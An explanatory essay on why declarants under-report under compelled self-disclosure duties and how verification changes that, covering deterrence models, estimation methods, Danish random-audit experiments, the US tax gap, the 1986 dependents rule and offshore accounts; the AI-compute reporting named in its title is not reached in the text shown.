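# Under-reporting in compelled self-disclosure, and what verification changes, from tax returns to AI training compute

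## What compelled self-disclosure is and how missing reports are measured

Compelled self-disclosure is a legal or treaty duty to report one's own assets or activities to an authority. The most familiar example is the income tax return, but fishing captains also keep catch logs, factories report their emissions, travellers fill in customs forms, and states list their nuclear material for international inspectors. More recently, legislators have placed such duties on companies that train the largest AI models. The declarant is the person, firm or state that must report. Under-reporting means declaring less than the rule requires, whether the declarant lied, forgot, read the rule narrowly or measured badly.

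Authorities rely on self-disclosure because finding everything out themselves would cost too much. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) modelled what an enforcement agency gains when people report their own harmful acts. The agency saves the effort of catching those who come forward, and those people face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. Neither gain helps with people who stay silent, so the agency needs verification for them, meaning a check that uses information the declarant does not control. A customs officer can verify a traveller's form by opening the suitcase, but not by asking the traveller to sign the form again.

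### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything that had to be declared. A traveller who paid $2,000 for a watch and declares its value as $200 has made an incorrect declaration. Another traveller who declares the watch at its true price but omits a camera that also had to be declared has made a correct but incomplete one.

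Both terms are standard in nuclear safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their nuclear material to peaceful uses. The agency's glossary, IAEA (2022), defines undeclared material as material that a state had a duty to declare and did not. By the same reasoning, a camera worth less than the customs allowance is not an omission, because the traveller had no duty to declare it.

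Completeness is much harder to check than correctness, because an inspector can go down the list of declared items but has no list of what is missing. Richard Hooper, a former safeguards official, explained in an article for the IAEA (2003) that inspectors had to look at the state as a whole rather than site by site, comparing its declarations with import records, published research, environmental samples and tips from third parties. Even then, Hooper thought, they could not determine whether the declarations were complete without considerable help from the state.

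Tax agencies can find missing information more easily because they receive many third-party reports, which are reports on the declarant from someone else who holds the facts, such as an employer or a bank. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), runs two programmes that use these reports. *Compliance presence*, a chapter of the IRS's statistical yearbook, gives their results for fiscal 2025. One programme compares the reports with filed returns and follows up on wrong or missing lines. It closed 987,460 cases and added $5.9 billion in assessments. The other looks for people who filed no return, and closed 592,773 cases worth nearly $2.9 billion. Neither programme detects work done for cash when neither side has any paperwork.

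### Five failure conditions

Under-reporting gathers where one or more of five conditions hold.

1. Only the declarant holds the facts. A waiter's salary appears in the employer's report to the tax office, while cash tips may appear nowhere. In the United States, income on which employers both report and withhold tax, such as wages, had a net misreporting rate of only 1% in 2014–2016, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, an analysis by a budget watchdog.

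2. Disclosure costs more than the expected penalty for silence. The cost may be a tax bill. It may also be a lost licence, a public scandal or a secret that competitors would like to read.

3. The declarant decides what falls under the definition. If a town makes owners register "commercial" lettings, a landlord with three flats can conclude that they are all private. Nobody has told a lie, and a prosecutor would have to argue about the meaning of a word.

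4. The declarant has not looked, or uses a method that under-counts. A homeowner who never tested the cellar for radon can truthfully report no known radon. Heavier fines for lying do nothing here, and a duty to report only what one knows can even reward ignorance.

5. The authority cannot or will not act on what it receives. Forms pile up, nobody compares them with anything, and declarants notice. Capacity can also shrink quickly. After staff cuts, IRS revenue from audits fell from $10.0 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, as CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reported from a Treasury watchdog's findings. New audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell by 27% in the same year, according to the tax site Taxgirl (2026).

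Some of these conditions involve more dishonesty than others. Declarants who take advantage of being the only ones who know the facts, or who weigh the fine against the harm from disclosing, usually know what they have left out. But declarants who read the requirement narrowly or use a poor method can leave out a lot without intending to. So even if most declarants are honest, their declarations may be incomplete.

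### When hiding pays

*Income tax evasion* (Allingham and Sandmo, 1972) treats the decision to hide income as an investment choice. Declared income is the safe asset, since the taxpayer knows how much tax it will bear. Undeclared income is the risky asset, since the taxpayer pays no tax on it if it goes undetected but pays the tax and a penalty if it is found.

Suppose that the tax due on some item is T, that the chance of detection is p, and that the fine is a share f of the tax hidden, on top of the tax itself. A declarant who reports the item pays T. A declarant who hides it pays nothing with probability 1 − p, and T(1 + f) with probability p. On average, hiding therefore costs p(1 + f)T. A risk-neutral declarant, one who cares only about the average, hides the item when p(1 + f)T is less than T, which is to say when

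p(1 + f) < 1.

T cancels out, so the size of the tax bill does not affect the choice. With a fine of half the hidden tax (f = 0.5), the break-even value of p is 1/1.5, so hiding pays unless the authority catches at least two thirds of cases.

*An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo's later survey of the field, gives the condition as t > pθ, where t is the tax rate and θ is the rate that a caught evader pays on hidden income. Setting θ equal to t(1 + f) gives the rule above. In Sandmo's example, θ is twice the tax rate, so the break-even chance of detection is one half. Risk aversion does not change the condition, because the stakes on the first hidden dollar are so small that even a risk-averse taxpayer can decide by the average outcome. It does limit how much the taxpayer hides after that.

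Actual audit rates are far below one half. The agency examined 0.44% of individual returns for tax years 2013 to 2021, according to a notice from the IRS (2024). The website Big Ideas for Small Business quotes a newer official figure of 0.36%, for tax years 2015 to 2023. If the chance of detection were 0.36%, the fine would have to be about 277 times the hidden tax for honesty to be cheaper. Taken literally, the rule predicts that nearly everyone cheats, but the IRS (2024) estimates that Americans paid about 85% of the tax they owed for tax year 2022 voluntarily and on time.

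Much of the puzzle goes away if p is the chance of being caught rather than the audit rate. An employee who hides a wage that the employer reports is virtually certain to be caught, so p is close to 1 for that income even without an audit. Agencies also target their audits. For tax year 2021, the IRS examined 6.6% of returns with incomes of $10 million or more. Taxpayers also base their decision on the chance they believe they face, which Sandmo notes may be much higher than the true one.

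Stigma and conscience account for the rest. Sandmo adds to the model a stigma that follows exposure and, separately, a bad conscience about evading, whether or not it is exposed. Because of conscience, the gain from evading must exceed the expected penalty by some margin before people hide any income. The basic model also treats discovery as conviction, but a court may reject the authority's assessment. This makes the penalty less certain than the statute suggests, and so makes evasion more attractive.

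It is less clear whether conscience has the same effect on firms. The "Harrington paradox" is the claim that firms obey environmental rules more than weak enforcement would predict. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, found that Norwegian enforcement data fit this claim at first glance, but then questioned whether there is a paradox to explain.

The rule also applies to disclosure duties outside tax if T stands for whatever the declarant loses by disclosing. A fine that would ruin a household may then be too small relative to T to deter hiding. Suppose that an honest report would cost a company $100 million in delays and lost sales, that a company caught hiding the facts bears the same loss, and that the law caps the fine at $1 million. Then f is 0.01, and the company does better by hiding the facts unless the chance of detection exceeds 99%.

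### Four ways to estimate what is missing

Nobody keeps a register of undeclared things, so researchers and authorities have to infer any figure for them from random audits, comparisons with other records, independent sensors or opened archives.

**Random audits.** The authority picks declarants at random, examines them closely and scales the result up to everyone. Ordinary audits can't be scaled up this way because many are chosen for looking suspicious. In fiscal 2025 the IRS closed 497,621 audits and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, about $54,000 per audit. Multiplying that average by the number of taxpayers would give a total far too high. Danish researchers and tax officials did audit taxpayers at random, in an experiment covered with the evidence on income tax.

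The American estimate of the "tax gap", the difference between tax owed and tax paid on time, also rests largely on audits. For tax year 2022 the IRS put the gap at $696 billion. Of this, $539 billion came from understated tax on returns filed on time and $63 billion from people who did not file on time. The remaining $94 billion was tax that people had reported but not paid on time, so it does not reflect under-reporting. The IRS projected these figures from behaviour found in audits for 2014–2016. It warns that, for lack of data, the projections do not fully capture foreign and illegal income, digital assets or income that passes through partnerships and similar entities. Outsiders often hold few records of such income, so the estimate is probably weakest where it would be most useful.

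IRS examiners also miss some under-reporting, so the agency adds a statistical correction for what they fail to detect. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the IRS does not know whether this correction is too large or too small. The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* describes how the 2025 update to the tax gap estimates did not arrive on time, just as staffing changes made it more interesting.

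Random checks are also how an inspector tests a long list without going through all of it. If a share q of the declared items is false, one random check misses the falsehoods with probability 1 − q, and n checks all miss them with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of finding at least one false item is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 5% of items are false, the chance that 45 checks find at least one false item is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%. For a long list, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the list's length. Rarer falsehoods require more checks. If only 1% of items are false, 45 checks find one just 36% of the time, and reaching 90% takes 230 checks.

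All of this concerns whether the declared items are described correctly. Suppose a warehouse owner declares 1,000 crates and keeps another 500 undeclared in a shed. An inspector who checks 45 crates from the declared list, or all 1,000, may find every label true but would not find the crates in the shed.

**Matching against other records.** To find the shed, the inspector needs a second list, such as the haulier's delivery notes. Every delivery with no matching crate is a lead. The inspector can also use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how much is on neither.

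Say that one list has 200 items and another has 150, and that 60 items appear on both. The second list thus caught 60 of the 200 items on the first, or 30%. If it caught the same 30% of everything that exists, then its 150 items are 30% of the total, and the total is 500. In general,

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared items. The two lists together name 290 different items, so some 210 are on neither.

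The formula's weak point is its assumption that the lists are independent, meaning that an item's presence on one makes it no more likely to be on the other. In practice, big and conspicuous items tend to appear on both, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate. With 100 shared items instead of 60, the same lists would imply only 300 in all. Missed matches raise the estimate, because an item spelled differently on each list looks like two items. If the clerk misses 10 of the 60 true matches, the estimate rises to 600. The estimate also leaves out items that could never have appeared on either list, such as deliveries by private car at night.

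**Independent sensors**, run by someone other than the declarant, can measure the activity itself or a trace of it. If the restaurants on a street report using 800 cubic metres of water and the meter on the street's main shows 1,000, then 200 are unaccounted for. The meter reading doesn't depend on the restaurants' reports, so sensors are especially useful where declarants believe their own low figures. But the meter can't show which restaurant under-reported, and part of the gap may be a leaking pipe. Sensors also can't detect amounts below a certain size, and if a sensor takes readings only occasionally, someone has to estimate what happened in between.

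**Opened archives.** Many declarants keep a private, accurate record alongside the one they submit, and a leak, a court order or a change of government may expose it. This method is the best at separating lies from errors, because a private record shows what the declarant knew on the day of the declaration. But these records tend to come out late, often too late for the authority to act on them. They are also not a random sample, so a customer file leaked from one bank with a bad reputation is poor evidence about banks in general.

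### What verification changes

Verification can uncover more of what was hidden, lead declarants to report more, change the activity itself, or push it to where the rule does not apply. These effects are easy to confuse because an authority usually sees only the total of what people declared and what inspectors found. A hypothetical factory emits 150 tonnes of a pollutant and declares 100. When inspections begin, one of four things happens.

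| What happens | Emitted at the factory | Emitted outside the rule's reach | Declared | Found by inspectors | Total on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before inspections | 150 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Inspectors find more | 150 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| The factory reports more | 150 | 0 | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| The factory emits less | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The factory moves work elsewhere | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

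In the last two cases, the official total is the same as it was before the inspections, although the under-reporting has ended. Nobody could tell from the record alone whether a third of the pollution had stopped or moved elsewhere.

In a small experiment by the Norwegian environmental regulator, inspectors found more violations in on-site audits than firms reported when they audited themselves (Telle 2013, *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*). Firms were randomly assigned to the two groups (Telle 2012, the working-paper version), so the gap suggests evasive reporting rather than worse firms in the group that inspectors visited. Announcing more frequent audits had no effect on compliance, but being audited substantially raised later compliance.

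However, a threat can work without a visit if it makes every false claim easy to check. American taxpayers may reduce their tax by claiming dependents, mostly children. The Los Angeles Times' *7 Million 'Dependents' Have Vanished After Rule Revised* reported that 7 million dependents disappeared from tax returns after a 1986 law required taxpayers to list the Social Security numbers of all but the youngest. Some of these dependents were real people. According to an IRS study that the newspaper cites, more than 7% were people whom government programmes were actually supporting, and another 2% were children whom both divorced parents had claimed. The response was much larger than that of the Norwegian firms, probably because a number on the form allows each claim to be looked up, while the firms had heard only that a visit was somewhat more likely.

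Compliance can improve even as the regulated activity increases. In another study of Norwegian plants, Telle found that a higher probability of inspection was associated with fewer violations but higher emissions, so someone who counted only violations would have wrongly concluded that the air was getting cleaner. Telle considers whether the regulator's practice gives plants a reason to behave this way.

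A later count may also be higher than an earlier one because it includes more kinds of things. If a town registers 900 dogs and an inspector later counts 1,600 dogs and cats, the difference can't measure unregistered dogs until the cats are subtracted. The same problem is less obvious in official statistics. The American rate of voluntary tax compliance for 2008–2010 was 81.7%, a few points below the estimates for 2001 and 2006. The Tax Foundation reports that the IRS attributed most of the fall to new methods and newly added components of the tax gap, rather than to changes in taxpayers' behavior. Economic growth can also make the gap larger without a fall in compliance. The gap for 2022 was $200 billion larger than the one for 2014–2016, but the economy had grown by 41% and the compliance rate was still about 85%.

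The later count therefore has to use the rule that was in force when the declarant filled in the form. Some of what it adds will be items the declarant was required to report but left out, and only these are under-reporting. Items the rule did not cover may show that it was too narrow, but the declarant did not hide them.

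## Income tax: evasion with and without reports from third parties

In 2007 and 2008 the Danish tax agency, SKAT, and a group of economists ran an experiment within the agency's audit programme, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010). SKAT drew a random sample of 42,784 taxpayers, of whom 17,764 were self-employed and the rest were employees, pensioners or people on benefits. It audited the returns filed in 2007 by a randomly chosen half of the sample and did not audit the other half, even when a return looked suspicious enough to be audited in a normal year.

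The audits covered every line of the return and used 21% of SKAT's auditing resources for the year. SKAT did not announce them or tell the people it audited that they were part of a study, so they had good reason to think they could be audited again. In spring 2008 SKAT sent letters telling a random third of the employees that it would certainly audit their next return, and another third that it would audit half of the people in their group. The remaining employees got no letter.

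### How much Danes hid

The auditors found that Danes had under-reported their net income by about 1.8%. Third parties had reported 95% of that income to SKAT, and taxpayers left out only 0.3% of it. They left out 37% of the other 5%, which no third party reported. That 5% accounted for 87% of the evasion the auditors found. Evasion here means any shortfall that an auditor corrected, deliberate or not. SKAT rarely imposes fines, because its examiners find it hard to tell fraud from an honest mistake.

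The 37% probably overstates how much of their income people hid, because it is a share of net income. For example, someone who earns 100 from odd jobs and has 80 in deductions has a net income of 20. Hiding 10 would conceal a tenth of the earnings but half of the net income. Kleven and colleagues also give rates for positive income items alone, which avoid this problem.

| Type of income | Share hidden when a third party reported it | Share hidden when only the taxpayer did |
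|---|---|---|
| All net income | 0.3% | 36.9% |
| Positive items only | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| Self-employment income | 0.9% | 11.6% |

In the abstract of the *Econometrica* version, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) describe the evasion rate only as "close to zero" for income reported by third parties and "substantial" for self-reported income. That difference is more certain than any single estimate of the rate for self-reported income.

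Self-employed people have a high overall rate of evasion, but they were almost as honest as employees about the payments that customers had reported to SKAT, the Danish tax authority. Their evasion therefore has little to do with the character of people who work for themselves. Withholding, in which an employer deducts tax before paying the wage, is also not the main reason people declare income that third parties report. Taxpayers hid 0.2% of such income where the payer withheld tax and 2.1% where it did not. Both rates are far below those for income that only the taxpayer reports.

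All of these figures are minimums, because auditors can't find cash that left no trace. Most untraceable income falls in the self-reported category, so the true gap in evasion between that category and income reported by third parties is probably larger. Disclosure fails here because only the taxpayer has the facts.

### Why a missing wage is so easy to catch

By the end of January, Danish employers, banks and pension funds report to SKAT, the tax agency, what they paid each person in the previous year. SKAT enters these amounts on a tax return, which it sends to the taxpayer in mid-March. The taxpayer has until 1 May to change it, so an employee who wanted to hide wages would have to change a figure that SKAT had already filled in. A computer then compares the final return with SKAT's records and flags suspicious returns for an examiner.

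Kleven and colleagues build this into the standard model of evasion. The deterrence rule p(1 + f) < 1 treats the chance of detection, p, as fixed. They let it rise with the amount hidden, and a taxpayer who cares only about the average outcome then stops hiding more at the point where

p(1 + f)(1 + ε) = 1.

Here f is the fine as a share of the hidden tax, and ε is the percentage by which p rises when the hidden amount grows by 1%. The new factor is needed because hiding one more krone makes the taxpayer more likely to lose the gain on all the other hidden kroner.

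Suppose an employee earns a wage of 300,000 kroner and another 15,000 from cash jobs. If the employee leaves out only the cash, the return still matches the employer's report. Leaving out 16,000 puts the return 1,000 kroner below that report, and the audit that follows may turn up the cash as well. Just beyond 15,000, the chance of detection, p, therefore rises sharply and ε is very large. If ε is 9 and the fine is half the hidden tax, the employee stops hiding income once p reaches 1/15, or about 7%. If p were fixed, it would have to be at least two thirds to deter evasion. So the employee hides all of the cash and none of the wage, even though the risk of detection remains low.

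The argument assumes that the employer tells the truth. An employer and an employee can agree to report 20,000 kroner of a 30,000-kroner monthly wage and settle the rest in cash. SKAT would then find that their two false figures matched. Kleven and colleagues note that three of them had shown in earlier theoretical work that such deals cannot last in large firms with verifiable business records, even if audits are rare and fines low. A large firm needs accurate payroll records, and any employee with a grudge could take them to the tax office. In a firm of four people who have all agreed to the deal, nobody has a reason to do so. The Danish audits fit this account. Employees of firms with fewer than ten workers were more likely to have errors in their returns, even after the economists controlled for the amount of self-reported income.

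A third-party report is only as reliable as the third party is independent of the taxpayer, and it adds nothing if both gain from the same lie.

### Past audits and threatening letters

The 2007 audits raised the net income that people reported a year later. It grew by 2,554 kroner (about $500) more in the audited half than in the other half, which is 45% of what the auditors had added to the average return. Self-reported income accounted for 2,322 kroner of the difference, and the audits had no clear effect on income that third parties reported.

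This may be partly because SKAT contacts taxpayers only when an examiner has found something that looks wrong. Most people who learn that they were audited therefore also learn that the audit succeeded. They would then raise their estimate of p for the income they could still hide, whereas for wages it was already close to 1.

The letters had a smaller effect. Among employees who received none, 13.4% changed the return that SKAT had filled in for them. A letter raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, and nearly all the additional changes increased reported income. Telling employees that an audit was certain had about twice the effect of telling them the chance was 50%. Employees whom SKAT had audited in 2007 hardly responded to the letters, presumably because they already expected close scrutiny.

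The guarantee of an audit had an effect of only one in 60, perhaps because SKAT sent no letters to the self-employed, who had the most to hide, and because audits don't detect all evasion.

Tax rates affected evasion less than the chance of detection did. For self-employed Danes, the tax on an additional krone jumped from 49% to 62% once taxable income passed 318,700 kroner, and almost five times as many reported an income at that threshold as in the neighbouring bands. Most of this cluster remained after auditors corrected the returns. The economists estimated that detectable evasion accounted for only about a third of the response, and that the rest came from legal avoidance or real changes such as working less.

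### The American tax gap

American estimates show a similar pattern. According to the Tax Policy Center, taxpayers misreport about 55% of income subject to little or no third-party reporting, such as some business, farm and rental income, compared with 1% of wages. The IRS put under-reporting of individual income tax at $381 billion for tax year 2022. CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* attributes $179 billion of this to income with little or no reporting, including $117 billion from people who run their own non-farm businesses. The $606 billion in the title is what remains of the $696 billion tax gap after late payments and enforcement.

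The American 55% and the Danish 37% aren't directly comparable. The IRS adds an estimate of what its auditors missed, while Kleven and colleagues count only what auditors found. The IRS also divides by the sum of gains and losses, counting both as positive numbers, which avoids the problem with net income.

In *The Federal Tax Gap*, a briefing for Congress, McDermott (2023) calls projections like the one for 2022 cruder than the IRS's formal estimates. The Tax Policy Center reports that while the 2025 update was still outstanding, IRS head Frank Bisignano told Congress that the agency was reviewing how much of the gap was "addressable".

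### The missing dependents

Taxpayers can also lower their tax by adding something false to the return, such as a child who does not exist. Like hiding cash, this understates taxable income, but it is easier to check because it makes the return incorrect rather than incomplete.

Before the 1986 rule on dependents' Social Security numbers, the IRS had nothing to check claims for dependents against. It asked Congress for the rule because it estimated that taxpayers falsely claimed 8.3 million children a year, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. For tax year 1987, the rule applied to dependents aged five and over. The number of dependents claimed fell by 7 million, or 9% of the 77 million on the previous year's returns. The Christian Science Monitor's *IRS Says US Taxpayers Invent Kids as Tax Dodge* put the additional revenue at $2.9 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Religious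 Objections to Use of Social Security Numbers on Tax Returns* cites a later IRS count that put the drop at 7.5 million.

John Szilagyi, the IRS researcher who designed the rule, thought that 80% of the children missing from tax returns had probably never existed. But he was judging his own proposal, and the fall in claims doesn't prove that every missing child was invented. Parents had to get cards for an estimated 9 million children, and some may not have got them in time.

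The rule did not come close to ending false claims. GAO's *Erroneous Dependent and Filing Status Claims* (1993) reports that random audits for tax year 1988 still found about 9 million dependents whom taxpayers should not have claimed. If 8.3 million claims had been false before the rule and 7 million of those had disappeared, only about 1.3 million should have remained. The IRS must have underestimated the original number of false claims or used a narrower definition of them.

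GAO reviewed 554 of the audited returns and found that in 73% of the erroneous claims, the taxpayer failed the "support test", which required paying more than half of the dependent's living costs. Of these taxpayers, 57% had not paid that much. The other 43% couldn't show whether they had, because they had not kept adequate records of costs such as food, rent and clothing. Most of the dependents in these cases were presumably real people, and a number on a form can't show who supported them. So the rule worked well against invented dependents, but not where taxpayers had to apply a vague definition or had not kept track of what they spent.

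GAO estimated that the IRS could have caught 39% of the errors by checking every number against other returns and government records. Finding the rest would have taken interviews or a look at the taxpayer's papers. The IRS checked only about 3% of the numbers, although GAO thought that a full check would bring in $751 million at a cost of about $52 million. Compelled disclosure can fail when the authority does not act on what it receives, as the IRS mostly did not here. Millions of claims had disappeared anyway, which suggests that many taxpayers thought the IRS was checking far more than it was.

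A similar rule followed in 1989, requiring parents who claimed the childcare tax credit to name the person they paid. According to the Christian Science Monitor, the number of parents claiming the credit fell by 30%, and 2.6 million babysitters effectively disappeared from tax returns. Some of those sitters had been taking unreported cash, which suited both them and the parents until the parents had to report it.

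### What random audits miss

Even when auditors pick taxpayers at random, they may look in the wrong places for hidden income. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, studied the IRS's random audits for 2006–2013, which covered 105,167 taxpayers. Through most of the income distribution, the auditors found that people had hidden 4% to 5% of their true income. In the top 0.01%, they found less than 1%, which at face value would suggest that the richest Americans report their income most honestly.

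Guyton and colleagues checked this against other evidence. Taxpayers who admitted to hidden foreign accounts in 2009–2012 came disproportionately from the very top of the income distribution, and random audits had rarely detected such accounts even where they existed. Private businesses were a bigger gap in the audits. Many American firms pay no income tax themselves and pass their profits on to the owners' personal returns. Examiners who audited an owner usually did not check whether the firm had calculated its profit honestly, so up to half of the taxable income at the very top was not fully examined. When the IRS audited a small random sample of S corporations, a common type of such firm, it found that they under-reported about 20% of their net income, five times the rate that the personal audits had found for income from these private businesses.

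In Guyton and colleagues' model, concealment is also more profitable for the rich because much of its cost is fixed. Paying $50,000 a year to run a shell company makes sense for someone hiding $1 million in tax, but not for someone hiding $10,000. The rich also face more audits, so they gain more from hiding money where an auditor won't find it.

With the missing evasion added back, total unreported income rises by between 11% and 29%. The top 1%'s share of it rises much more, from 11.4% to between 20% and 44%. That range is wide because Guyton and colleagues had too little data to correct the audits precisely and had to use three sets of assumptions. They stress that the blind spots come from the audit procedures of the time. Choosing taxpayers at random doesn't prevent an examiner from inspecting a firm's books.

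There is also a dispute about how to scale audit findings up to a national total. Auditors found that taxpayers had hidden 4% of all true income in these years, but the official estimate was 11%, so most of the official figure is evasion that no auditor found. For decades the IRS made this adjustment by multiplying what auditors detected by 3.28, a factor based on a survey from 1976. Kleven and colleagues consider the resulting totals rough approximations at best. Roughly, the current method compares examiners who handled similar returns and infers from the most successful ones how much the others missed, so it can't detect evasion where no examiner looks.

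It also doesn't show who hid the money. In an earlier version of their paper, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) estimated that unreported income rose from 7% of true income in the bottom half of the distribution to more than 20% in the top 1%. Only 6 percentage points of the top 1%'s figure were sophisticated evasion that audits had missed, so the result also depended heavily on how they distributed the rest. After the estimates were criticized, Reck, Risch and Zucman, three of the paper's five authors, stood by the finding that random audits "substantially under-measure tax evasion at the top". The 2025 version keeps that finding but warns that the IRS's correction makes the distribution of unreported income very uncertain. There is strong evidence that audits missed a lot of evasion at the top, but not for any exact figure for the top 1%.

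### Conscience or detection?

Many economists have argued that people pay more tax than the deterrence rule predicts because of norms, such as guilt, patriotism or the sense that their neighbours pay too.

The Danish results are hard to reconcile with a strong form of this argument. Danes declared nearly all of the income that SKAT could see and far less of the income that it could not, and there is no obvious reason why guilt should apply to wages but not to cash. The letters are further evidence against it, since they changed the chance of an audit but presumably not people's morals. Kleven and colleagues also found that social and economic traits, including gender, age, marital status and church membership, explained about 2% of the variation in whether a return contained an error. The presence and size of self-reported income, together with SKAT's own warning flags, explained about 17%.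 Kleven and colleagues also cite an American experiment by Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod in which appeals to fairness and social norms did not improve compliance.

But the experiment did not rule out a role for norms. SKAT randomly assigned audits and letters but not third-party reporting, so people more willing to cheat may have chosen work that pays in cash. Church membership is also a crude measure of conscience. And if nearly all Danes share a norm of paying tax, comparing them with one another will not reveal its effect, even if it greatly raises compliance nationwide.

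Claims for dependents are better evidence that conscience limits evasion. Until 1987, almost any American taxpayer could have invented a child at little risk, because the IRS had no Social Security number to check and audited only about 1% of returns. Yet even on Szilagyi's estimate, invented children made up only about 7% of the dependents claimed in 1986. Most people passed up an easy tax cut, either because they were honest or because they overestimated the risk.

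## Foreign bank accounts: leaks, amnesties and automatic exchange

Most rich countries tax their residents on income from anywhere in the world. Keeping money in a foreign bank is legal, but the owner has to declare the interest, dividends and capital gains it earns. Many countries also require owners to report the account itself. In the United States, anyone whose foreign accounts together exceed $10,000 at some point in the year must file a form called the FBAR (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2019, *Taxing Hidden Wealth*). French residents have had to declare every foreign account since 1990 (Davoine, Le Guern Herry and colleagues, 2026, *Global Transparency and Tax Enforcement on Foreign Capital*).

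For decades many account holders ignored these duties. A bank at home reports the interest its customers earn to the tax office, but banks in tax havens (places with low taxes and strict financial secrecy) reported nothing to the customer's own country. Swiss bankers who handed over client lists faced criminal charges. A tax authority could sometimes ask a haven's government about a particular person, but only if it already had evidence against them. In practice, only the account holder could tell the authority about the account.

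Heavy penalties did not make up for this. By 2009 an American who wilfully failed to report an account risked a fine of $100,000 or half its balance, whichever was greater. Suppose an account holds $1 million and earns 4% a year, taxed at 30%. Hiding it saves $12,000 a year and risks a fine of $500,000, about 42 times the tax. Under the deterrence rule p(1 + f) < 1, where p is the yearly chance of detection and f is the fine as a multiple of the tax, hiding the account pays if p is below about 2.3%, and before 2008 it probably was.

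### What leaked client lists showed

In 2007 Hervé Falciani, a systems engineer at HSBC's private bank in Switzerland, copied its internal records on 30,412 clients. He gave the records to the French government, which passed them on to other countries. For *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019) worked with the tax authorities of Norway, Sweden and Denmark, which had found matching tax and wealth records for about 90% of the accounts with a possible Scandinavian connection. HSBC had noted the real owners even of accounts in the name of shell companies, so the authorities could look up what each owner had declared.

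In Denmark and Norway, 90% to 95% of the account holders on the HSBC list had not declared the income. The list covers only one bank, but its clients came from a mix of countries that closely resembled that of Swiss banks as a whole. US Senate investigators also found that 85% to 95% of American-owned accounts at two larger Swiss banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, were undeclared.

The richer a household was, the more likely it was to hide money. Among households in the lower half of the top 1%, 0.07% had an undeclared HSBC account. In the top 0.01%, where each household owned more than $44.5 million, the share was 0.94%, about 13 times as high. These figures cover only one bank, which held about 2% of the world's offshore wealth. Account holders kept around 40% of their wealth there, whether they were rich or extremely rich.

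Alstadsæter and her co-authors found the same pattern in two other sets of records. The Panama Papers, a leak from a law firm that set up shell companies, named 1.2% of the top 0.01% in Norway and Sweden and less than 0.2% of every group below. The leak is weaker evidence of evasion because shell companies have legal uses. The 8,233 Norwegian and Swedish households that admitted to hidden assets under amnesties included 14% of the top 0.01%.

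To estimate the lost tax, the economists started from the 1.6% of household wealth that Scandinavians held in havens in 2007. They assumed that owners had hidden 90% of it, that about half belonged to the top 0.01%, as in the leak and the amnesties, and that it earned 4.5% a year. On these assumptions, the top 0.01% evaded about 25% of the tax they owed. The figure falls to 12% if only Swiss accounts are included, and rises to 40% if Scandinavians kept as much offshore as the world average. Even 12% is about three times the rate that random audits found at the top. The Danish audit results could hardly have included this money, because examiners passed suspected foreign accounts to a special unit whose findings were left out.

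In their 2019 paper, Alstadsæter and colleagues suggested that the merely rich hid so much less because banks preferred the very richest clients. Every additional client brings in fees but also makes a leak more likely, so a bank that sells secrecy does best with a small number of enormous accounts. They also considered a simple fixed cost of concealment, but thought it too small to explain the pattern because a shell company costs only a few hundred dollars. Guyton and colleagues later pointed to fixed costs as the explanation. The bank and fixed-cost explanations are compatible if the very rich buy more elaborate arrangements than a single shell company.

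The Danish tax authority had to drop many of the cases based on the leaked HSBC list, because a stolen file was generally not enough to prove in court that an account existed, and neither the taxpayers nor the Swiss authorities would cooperate.

### The American crackdown

The United States pursued the banks. Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS employee, revealed that the bank was helping Americans evade tax, and in July 2008 a judge allowed the IRS to demand information about UBS's American customers without naming them. UBS paid a $780 million fine and agreed to identify 4,450 of the 52,000 customers the government had asked about. In March 2009 the IRS opened an amnesty. Participants escaped prosecution if they paid six years of back taxes with interest, plus penalties of 20% of the unpaid tax and 20% of the value of the assets.

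About 90,000 US residents disclosed foreign accounts for the first time in 2009, up from about 40,000 a year previously. Johannesen and colleagues attribute the additional 50,000 people, with accounts worth about $100 billion, to the crackdown. Only about 15,000 of them used the amnesty. The other 35,000 or so made "quiet" disclosures, in which they began filing the form without admitting past wrongdoing. They avoided the amnesty's penalties but could still face prosecution if the IRS looked into their past. People with large or Swiss accounts, who had more to fear, were more likely to choose the amnesty.

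Ignorance of the form can't explain the whole increase. Some quiet disclosers had never heard of it, and the IRS told people who had paid all their tax to file it late and stay out of the amnesty. But outside the amnesty, the number of new filers with accounts in tax havens tripled, while the number without such accounts rose by 65%. New filers also began to report more investment income on their tax returns, but American banks did not report a matching rise, so the additional income very likely came from abroad.

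The crackdown raised tax revenue by $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year. The $100 billion revealed was only about a tenth of what Americans are thought to have held offshore, though some of the rest had already been declared.

### Automatic exchange

Pursuing one bank at a time was slow, and governments wanted something closer to the third-party reports they already had for wages. In 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to report their American customers or face a tax on payments from the United States. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, followed in 2014 with the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). Under the CRS, a bank identifies customers who live abroad and reports their balances, interest, dividends and asset sales to its own government. That government sends the data once a year to the countries where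 the customers live. Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

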